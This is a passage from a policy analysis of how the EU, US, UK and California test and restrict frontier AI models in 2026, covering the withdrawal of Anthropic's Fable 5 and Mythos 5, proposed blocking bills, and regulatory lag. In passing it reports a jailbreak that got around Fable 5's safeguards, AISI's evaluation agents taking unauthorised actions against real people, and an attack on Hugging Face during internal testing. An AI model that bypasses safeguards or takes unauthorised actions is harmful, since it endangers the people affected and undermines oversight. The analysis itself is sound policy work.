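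A rough calculation shows what 40 people could do. Suppose that a thorough evaluation takes five testers 20 working days for each of the Code's four main risks:

5 × 20 × 4 = 400 person-days

An office of forty people working 220 days a year has 8,800 person-days. If they spend a quarter of that time (2,200 person-days) on testing and the rest on reading reports, questioning companies and legal work, they can test five or six models a year. That would be a useful sample of new models, but the office could not test every one before release.

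Whether a sample is enough depends on how the office chooses it. Suppose developers release 20 covered models a year, and the office tests five at random and spots a badly designed evaluation half the time. The office then has a 12.5% chance of catching a developer with such an evaluation. With a maximum fine of 3% of yearly sales, the developer's expected penalty is at most 0.375% of sales, or $75 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. A company might accept that risk to avoid delaying an important launch.

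If tips from employees, complaints from customers and alerts from the Scientific Panel gave the office a 60% chance of picking the right model, the chance of catching the developer would rise to 30% and the expected penalty to $180 million. So the office can gain more from good information about where to look than from a modest increase in staff. It would still need to use its testing power often enough for developers to take the threat seriously. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, has already complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

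California's problem is harder to solve because the state has no power to test models, and hiring more staff would not change that. Outsiders can compare a company's published framework with its transparency report and point out gaps, and competitors and researchers have good reasons to do so. But they see only summaries, and the company decides what to leave out of them.

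## What happens when a model crosses a threshold

The mildest response to a model crossing a threshold is for the testers to tell the developer. A government can go further by demanding stronger safeguards, giving defenders early access so they can fix vulnerable systems, delaying the release, restricting who may use the model, or having it withdrawn. Each step usually burdens the developer more than the one before, and governments differ in how many they can take without the developer's consent.

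| Consequence | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the developer | NSA and CAISI can share results | AISI can share results | AI Office can raise concerns in a formal dialogue |
| Stronger safeguards | Developer decides, though Commerce can bargain over export licences | Developer decides | Commission can require them |
| Early access for defenders | Developer and government agree on partners | Developer decides | Developer decides |
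| Delayed release | Government can ask | Government can ask | No waiting period, but the Commission can restrict sales |
| Restricted users | Commerce can require export licences | No power written for AI | Commission can restrict availability |
| Withdrawal | No direct power, but an export control can force it | No power written for AI | Commission can require it |

The European Commission has the broadest written powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

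Under Article 93, the Commission needs "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it can demand measures to reduce a risk. Oddly, it can demand a model's withdrawal whenever that is necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect evidence at least as strong for a withdrawal, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

The American laws written for frontier AI are state laws, and they punish failures to publish or report. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation but cannot stop a release. Federal officials have to rely on laws written for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

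### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Order 14409. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. A small group of partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

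Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply and that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic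 had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Sacks described it as enabling "the operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the method was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

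If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which has the most to lose, and officials have not published a technical case of their own. But Anthropic named the models it used, and several are sold to the public, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the claim.

Officials may have had another reason for the export limits. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a concern that an organisation had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which one or how. That concern would explain an export control better than a jailbreak does, but it would not explain a ban on British or Japanese users.

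Anthropic's broader objection was that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every company. This is a persuasive argument against the standard, because AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which are far more serious, in every system it had tested up to October 2025. The argument is less persuasive in Fable's case because Anthropic had presented Mythos as exceptionally dangerous, which gave officials some reason to worry more about a flaw in its safeguards than about a similar flaw in a weaker model's. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that the company had in effect written the government's legal case in its own press releases.

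Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July.

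By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the government's own testers did not share the alarm that led to the shutdown.

The interruption hurt some of the people the administration wanted to help. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and many with access were using it to find flaws in their own systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders.

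### The legal basis

The letter followed a fast procedure that the Commerce Department had previously used to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under this procedure, the department tells one company that it needs a licence, and the requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

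Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but covered foreign nationals of every country. The letter also did not say which military use the models enabled.

The bigger doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it, since a user gets answers but never receives the weights. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. In response, the essay compares this to sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States, which the same rules do not treat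 as an export even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, but the letter covered the models as a whole. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. The department has stood by its decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

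### Planned classification and emergency power

Strictly speaking, neither model crossed a capability threshold in June. The classified benchmark did not exist yet, and Mythos's hacking ability had been well known since April. The news on 12 June was about Fable's safeguards.

A planned classification is based on tests of what a model can do, ideally before release, and has a known consequence. The June directive was an emergency response to a single report after release. It came from a department whose role under Order 14409 is to help build the test, not to make the final determination. Six days later, four Members of Congress (2026) from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether he had judged other models by the same standard, what Anthropic had to do to end the restriction and who would decide whether it had done enough. A planned classification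 would have settled most of these questions in advance.

Acting after release also makes a false alarm more expensive. Under the rule C / (C + L) for weighing a false alarm against a miss, officials should act at a 10% probability of danger if a miss is nine times as bad as needlessly delaying a model. Suppose that pulling the same model from people who already depend on it does four times as much harm as a delay. The line then rises to

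4 / (4 + 9) ≈ 31%

Officials should therefore want better evidence for withdrawing a model than for delaying its release. In June, they seem to have had less evidence than a thorough pre-release review would have given them.

Governments still need some power to act after release, because users find new attacks and thieves steal weights. Deciding which discoveries justify using that power is difficult. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets users do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass would score very low on the first measure. Companies benefit from a scale that rarely leads to withdrawal, so a government that used one would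 need to set the cut-off itself.

### How voluntary the American review is

The order rules out mandatory licensing, but a review is voluntary in practice only if a company can decline without suffering for it. The next test came when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

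OpenAI agreed, though it said a staggered launch was not its preferred approach. On 26 June it opened the model to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI did more testing while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July.

When Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted." A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Both statements can be legally correct, because Fable was under an export control and GPT-5.6 was not. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best product in an evening,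 so it had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

The government can also use its position as a customer to put pressure on companies. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. A divided federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The dispute was about contract terms, not testing, but it showed developers how much a quarrel with the administration can hurt them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Kahn noted that the export controls could put investors off.

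The administration says it had a specific, urgent problem and tried persuasion first. A senior official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and used export controls only as "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By this account, the administration issued the directive to punish Anthropic for refusing to fix a dangerous product, regardless of whether the company had volunteered for a review.

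The administration has also passed up chances to make its rules binding. In September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits, but it has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and still opposed federal legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A government that wanted to license models in secret would have little reason to accept such loose promises.

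Critics see the looseness as part of the problem. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use whenever someone reports a vulnerability. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Bloomberg that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. Ropes & Gray gives a less political reason to expect pressure: when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, others tend to judge a company's care by whether it has joined.

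The evidence supports the critics' point about companies' incentives, but not the claim that a hidden licensing system covers every model. Sacks himself said that the administration imposed the control after Anthropic refused its request. A developer with a powerful new model has to expect that officials could do the same again, regardless of section 3 of the order. That threat does not reliably encourage cooperation. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch, and the government still imposed the control. An unnamed legal expert told Bloomberg that such treatment could discourage other developers from working with the government at all.

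### Proposals for binding powers

By early December, members of Congress had three serious proposals to give the government explicit power to block models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft reported in September would have overridden them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

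| Proposal | Who decides | What the decision depends on | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | New regulator in Commerce | Whether the model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | New regulator in Commerce | Approval before an advanced model's release | Independent verification organisations |
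| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Commerce Secretary | Federal safety standards, and whether the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside companies |

The MONITOR Act differs most from the other two in that a developer would have to wait for officials to approve a model, so a slow or understaffed regulator could hold up a safe one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a release would go ahead unless officials stopped it, so the same regulator might let a dangerous model through. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

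The SAFE AI Act draft, the most ambitious proposal, would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. This would cover unreleased models, which rules triggered by release miss. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties.

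A developer could normally challenge a blocking order from any of these regulators in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless the final statute said otherwise. A judge would decide whether the agency had followed the law and had reasonable grounds. Congress exempted most export control decisions from that kind of review, so any of the bills could give developers more protection than Anthropic had in June. That protection would do little good if a case took a year and the model was out of date by then, so a good bill would also set a short deadline for the court or for an independent panel.

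Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a binding regime too. Days before the June letter, he argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also proposed letting the government stop a risky training run and having evaluators work inside the laboratories. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The outline leaves Congress to decide who in government would make the finding and how a company could appeal. Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was shaping the rules to suit itself. It is fair to suspect any company's proposal of this, though this one would also bind Anthropic.

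None of the three bills is close to becoming law. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless their sponsors reintroduce them, and only the SAFE AI Act draft has a Republican backer. Under that draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the safety standards were among them, the Secretary would until then decide which models to halt without any federal standard, much as Lutnick did in June.

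## How far the frameworks lag behind new models

Companies release stronger models every few weeks or months, so eighteen months is a long wait. Lag is the time between a change in what models can do and the rule or test that takes account of it, and it has four parts. The detection delay lasts from when a model gains an ability until someone measures it. The rule-making delay lasts from that measurement until a government adopts a rule. The test-building delay lasts from the rule's adoption until officials have a working test. The result delay lasts from when a developer finishes a model until officials learn how it scored.

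Apart from later revisions, a government makes the rule and builds the test only once for each ability, but it has to wait for test results with every new model. So even a country with a recent law and a good test may find out about each new model's abilities after the model's customers do.

### The timeline for 2026

Hacking is the ability for which governments moved fastest in 2026, so it gives the most favourable picture of lag.

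| Date | Event | Official tests at the time | Whether officials used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | AISI's hacking tasks and cyber ranges | Yes, with results on 13 April |
| 2 June | Trump signs Order 14409 | AISI's and CAISI's voluntary tests, with a classified benchmark due in 60 days | No new model to test |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Voluntary tests only | AISI and US officials attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch |
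| 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, then to everyone | Voluntary tests only | Yes, CAISI did more testing before the general release |
| 1 August | Benchmark and framework fall due | The White House said it had met the deadline | No public record |
| By mid-September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Classified benchmark, while AISI's riskiest cyber tests were on hold | No American result is public, but AISI reported on simulated attacks on 28 September |
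| September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations | Classified benchmark, while AISI's riskiest cyber tests were on hold | AISI did not receive the model, and no American result is public |

The table omits Google because little is public about official tests of its models. CAISI signed a testing agreement with Google DeepMind in May, and UK AISI expanded its partnership with the company in December 2025. But UK AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 has none devoted to a Google model.

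The AI Security Institute had already built its tasks, so it could publish its results for Mythos Preview six days after the model was announced. The US government issued its order 56 days after the announcement. The agencies then had 60 days for the benchmark and the framework, so the whole process took just under four months. It was this fast partly because the government kept the rule narrow and voluntary.

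The EU wrote binding rules on at least four kinds of risk, but took much longer to do it. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the Code of Practice came out in July 2025, and the Commission could not investigate breaches until August 2026. So for the first year of their duties, companies had to send the AI Office reports that it had no power to check. By early December, no test by the AI Office itself had become public.

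By September the main problem had shifted from having too few tests to being unable to run some of them. The AI Security Institute had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents took unauthorised actions against real people in July. It could resume most of its work only around 1 October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

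On 25 September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration dropped the request by 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

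For part of the autumn, the institute with the best-documented hacking tests could not run the riskiest of them and did not have access to one of the strongest models. American agencies may have tested both September models thoroughly, but nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether they did.

### Turning months into capability

How much a delay matters depends on how fast models improve. METR measures this with a time horizon, as AISI does, but reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On METR's largely software-based tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If the pace is steady, the time horizon grows over t months by a factor of

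2^(t/3.6)

For a 30-day review, t is about 0.99 months and the factor is 2^0.27, or about 1.2. The table compares this with METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time, which the essay *METR Time Horizons* describes.

| Period | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review window | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 60 days to build the American benchmark | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
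| Mythos Preview to the American framework (116 days) | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| One year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 17 months since the European Code | 26 times | 5.4 times |

These factors describe the best models available. The model under review stays much the same while officials test it, so a 30-day review leaves officials only slightly behind. By the time they finish, the best models may handle tasks about a fifth longer than at the start. A test that officials designed 17 months ago and never updated can fall much further behind, because its hardest tasks may now be among the easier things a leading model can do.

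The 26-fold figure is probably too high, because it applies the current pace to the whole period. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is a 27-fold increase in 20 months, or one doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the time horizon would have grown about 16-fold since the Code. This comparison is also rough, because METR added new and harder tasks between the two measurements.

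The calculation only illustrates what a delay might mean for safety. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* discusses critics' long-standing objections to treating METR's results as a measure of general AI progress. Epoch AI also looked for faster progress and found it on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error.

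Models do worse at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Officials can only guess whether models' knowledge of virology or skill at manipulation has also grown tenfold in a year.

Longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, either. A model that can tidy a database for 27 hours may pose no more risk than one that can do so for three. One short answer could be enough for a criminal who lacks a single fact about a toxin. Danger can also rise sharply when a model first completes the last step of an attack, even if its time horizon has barely increased.

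The formula is more useful for comparing delays with one another. AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon rose about sevenfold when it raised its token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. At METR's pace, sevenfold growth takes

3.6 × log₂ 7 ≈ 10 months

A tester who kept the lower limit could therefore miss about ten months of progress, more than twice as long as the United States took to produce a framework after Mythos Preview. The ten-month figure is approximate because the two organisations used different task sets. Still, a government that tested models badly could remain far behind even if it passed laws instantly.

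The same delay will also leave a framework further behind if progress speeds up. Halving the doubling time squares the growth over any fixed period, so tenfold growth in a year would become a hundredfold. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

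Governments would find this hard to confirm from public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave officials without the data they would need to plan their own timetable.

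### Where the time goes

Consultation causes much of the delay before a test exists. NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks is still a draft, eight months after the comment period closed. The agencies behind the American order had only 60 days to consult one another and produce the benchmark and the voluntary programme, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). They met the deadline without consulting the public, which helps to explain the framework's reportedly undefined terms. International agreement takes longer still. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 to reach a deal on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

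After officials have a test, they need people to run it. A small team can fall behind even if it has enough time, on average, to test every model. Suppose a team tests one model at a time, each test takes s working days, and models arrive at random. If the team is busy for a share ρ of its time, the average wait before a test begins is

s × ρ / (2(1 − ρ))

If a test takes 20 working days and a new model arrives every 25 on average, the team is busy 80% of the time. The average wait for a test to start is then 20 × 0.8 / 0.4, or 40 working days, so the result comes after 60, nearly three months. If a model arrives only every 40 working days on average, the team is busy half the time and the average wait falls to 10 days. Results still take an average of 30 working days, or six weeks, which is longer than the American review window. Teams with more staff can run tests in parallel, but they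 still need spare capacity to keep up when several companies release models at once.

Spare capacity is hard to get. AISI pays less than private companies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. Accidents also take up these people's time. After the July incident, several of the institute's teams worked on security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. AI models can run and mark many existing tests, but METR's experience suggests they cannot yet design good new ones.

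Security clearance makes the shortage worse for classified tests. A newly hired expert can't see the tasks until the government finishes a background check, which can take months. If the check took six months, the time horizon of the best models would roughly triple before the expert started work. A classified test also needs secure computers and rooms, so an agency can't quickly hand extra work to a university or a private laboratory. The government could shorten the wait by clearing people before it needs them, but it would then be paying some people who had little to do.

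Testers also have to wait for a developer to give them the model. AISI has no legal power to demand access, and in November a House of Commons committee listed this among the gaps in Britain's approach. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before the White House's reversal restored AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. The delay mattered because selected American organisations already had the model. In Europe, a developer's full report can also arrive three weeks after release.

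The most important cause may be that companies use models internally before any review. A company may use a new model for months before it plans a release, so officials who test it in the last month before release learn about risks that people have already run. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, and suits AI only if most of the risk comes from public use. The attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing supports this argument.

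The AI Security Institute gave a similar warning in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026. The paper argues that recent progress has outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, especially because risks now appear earlier, during development. The institute plans to work with developers on new practices and controls, which could later inform formal technical standards, but it does not seek to make any of them compulsory.

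This guidance identifies a gap that faster testing before release would not close. A review tied to the release date informs officials at only one point, while the model keeps changing through months of training. But the remedy would also be slow, because developers and the institute must first agree on good practice, then a standards body must write it down, and Parliament would have to legislate before anyone had to follow it.

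OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI is still working towards full safety cases and admits that AI models are hard to analyse so rigorously. The proposal would move the review from the end of training to points within it. If the company writes and judges the document itself, however, officials may learn about new models no sooner than they do now.

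### Whether a late rule is worth having

Some people conclude that fixed frameworks are useless, because the models that prompted them are out of date before the rules take effect. Their best example is California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 had used less compute than that. A developer can comply fully with such a rule while the danger it was meant to address increases in models it doesn't cover.

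Yet a rule that arrives too late for one model can still govern its successors. Mythos Preview prompted the American order, and by September a White House official was saying that the government's policy was to review "every new frontier model". Some parts of a regime also last longer than others. A duty to notify officials, give them access or report an incident works as well for a model with a 27-hour time horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon. Test tasks and numerical thresholds go out of date much faster, but officials can replace them without rewriting the rest. The European Act names no tests in its main article on evaluation, so its age matters less than the age of the tests developers choose.

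Late rules do permanent damage when a release can't be reversed. Once anyone can download a model, a rule that comes a year late mainly helps with the next generation of models. UK AISI found that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models with similar abilities would arrive between August and November 2026. The American framework was finished at the start of that period, and it reportedly excludes open-weight models.

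Governments could reduce the result delay by holding every release until testing is complete, but waiting has drawbacks too. An earlier draft of the American order gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Your AI Reference (2026), citing the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the administration pulled the draft over concerns about competition with China. METR's time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 in 90 days, compared with 1.2 in 30 days.

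That comparison overstates the harm to competitiveness, because a developer can train its next model while officials test the current one. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and each one waits 90 days. Its customers would get each model three months late, but they would still get a new one every four months. The delay would not grow with each release unless the company had to stop training or needed income from one model to pay for the next.

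A three-month delay would still do harm. A company could lose sales to a foreign rival that did not have to wait, and defenders would lack a better tool for finding flaws while attackers used whatever was already available. The June shutdown of Mythos 5 showed how much some defenders had come to rely on such a tool.

A delay is justified only if someone uses the time. In 30 days, a prepared team can run good tests and warn the operators of vulnerable systems. A longer window would have helped little in June, when the classified test did not exist, or for AISI in September, when its riskiest evaluations were on hold. Until officials can reliably finish a test in 30 days, they have a stronger case for more evaluators and earlier access than for a longer wait.

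## How tests and thresholds are revised

More evaluators and earlier access will not help much if officials are using outdated tests or thresholds. Someone needs the authority to change these, preferably without waiting for a legislature to act.

Four parts of an evaluation regime can go out of date separately: the figure that determines which models are covered (such as 10²⁵ FLOP), the capability threshold, the test set, and the procedure that sets who runs the tests, when, and with how much access.

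### Who can change what

| | EU | California | US (Order 14409) | UK (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage figure | Commission, by delegated act | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | No separate figure | No fixed figure |
| Capability threshold | Developers, in their own frameworks | Developers, in their own frameworks | Director of the NSA | No formal threshold |
| Test set | Developers, and the AI Office for its own tests | Developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | AISI |
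| Procedure | Commission, by implementing act, and the AI Office through the Code | Legislature | President for the order, agencies for the framework | AISI, by agreement with developers |

The European Commission has the clearest power to revise a threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The article leaves the Commission to judge when a revision is necessary.

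The Commission sets procedure through implementing acts, which settle how a law works in practice. It wrote the rules for its own model tests this way after a consultation, which Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them, and a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The state's November report has already proposed baseline standards for all AI companies, a broader change than a new threshold figure. New York copied California's definitions into its own law, so a change to California's law would not automatically apply there.

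The American order requires agencies to "develop and maintain" the classified benchmark, but the text in the Federal Register sets a deadline only for the first version. It sets no schedule for later versions and specifies no event that would require one. The Director of the NSA does not have to announce a change to the threshold. A model below the threshold in August could therefore be above it in December without having changed, and its developer might find out only by asking. No revision had become public by early December.

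AISI can change its tests whenever it likes, and often does. It has raised its token limits, begun building harder ranges and rewritten its rules on internet access since the July incident. This is easy partly because no legal duty depends on an AISI score. A regulator that changed its tests as freely could alter companies' obligations each time.

### Europe's unused power

Before the European Commission could enforce its rules, experts were already asking it to revise its compute threshold. In a statement published with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the independent chairs who had drafted the chapter warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover far more than the 5 to 15 companies they had assumed would have to follow it. They cited estimates of hundreds of models within a few years.

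France and Germany also pushed for a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. A lobbying submission in the German parliament's register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asked for a delegated act raising the threshold to 10²⁶.

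According to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission put a review of the threshold on its list of priorities for 2026 and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to a new figure, although tens of models were likely to pass the old one within months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in early December.

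EU lawmakers amended the Act itself through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became law in July, about eight months after the Commission proposed it. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and changed the articles on either side of the compute threshold, but not the threshold itself. The omnibus passed faster than a delegated act that the Commission has been able to adopt since 2024, even though full legislation is supposed to be slower. The delay in the delegated act seems to have come more from indecision than from procedure.

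The Commission may have avoided a mistake by not raising the threshold in 2025. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have excluded most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world. But keeping the threshold at 10²⁵ means that the rule covers a growing number of ordinary models.

The chairs suggested other tools, including a fast, reliable way for a developer to show that a model above the threshold does not belong in the class. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, also supported such a mechanism. If a model below the threshold does belong in the class, the European Commission can designate it, and has advised that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

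Both tools change the coverage of one model at a time, which takes staff time. If developers contested 200 models and each case occupied two officials for a week, the cases would take 2,000 person-days, almost a quarter of what a 40-person office can do in a year. Case-by-case corrections are therefore best for a few unusual models, and the Commission would still need a better general rule for the rest.

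### Keeping a threshold when the test changes

A capability threshold represents a level of ability, but officials have to express it as a score on a particular test. When they replace that test with a harder one, the same score indicates a higher level of ability.

A simple model from educational testing shows how to convert the score. Let θ be a model's ability and b the difficulty of the test, measured on the same scale. The share of tasks the model passes is

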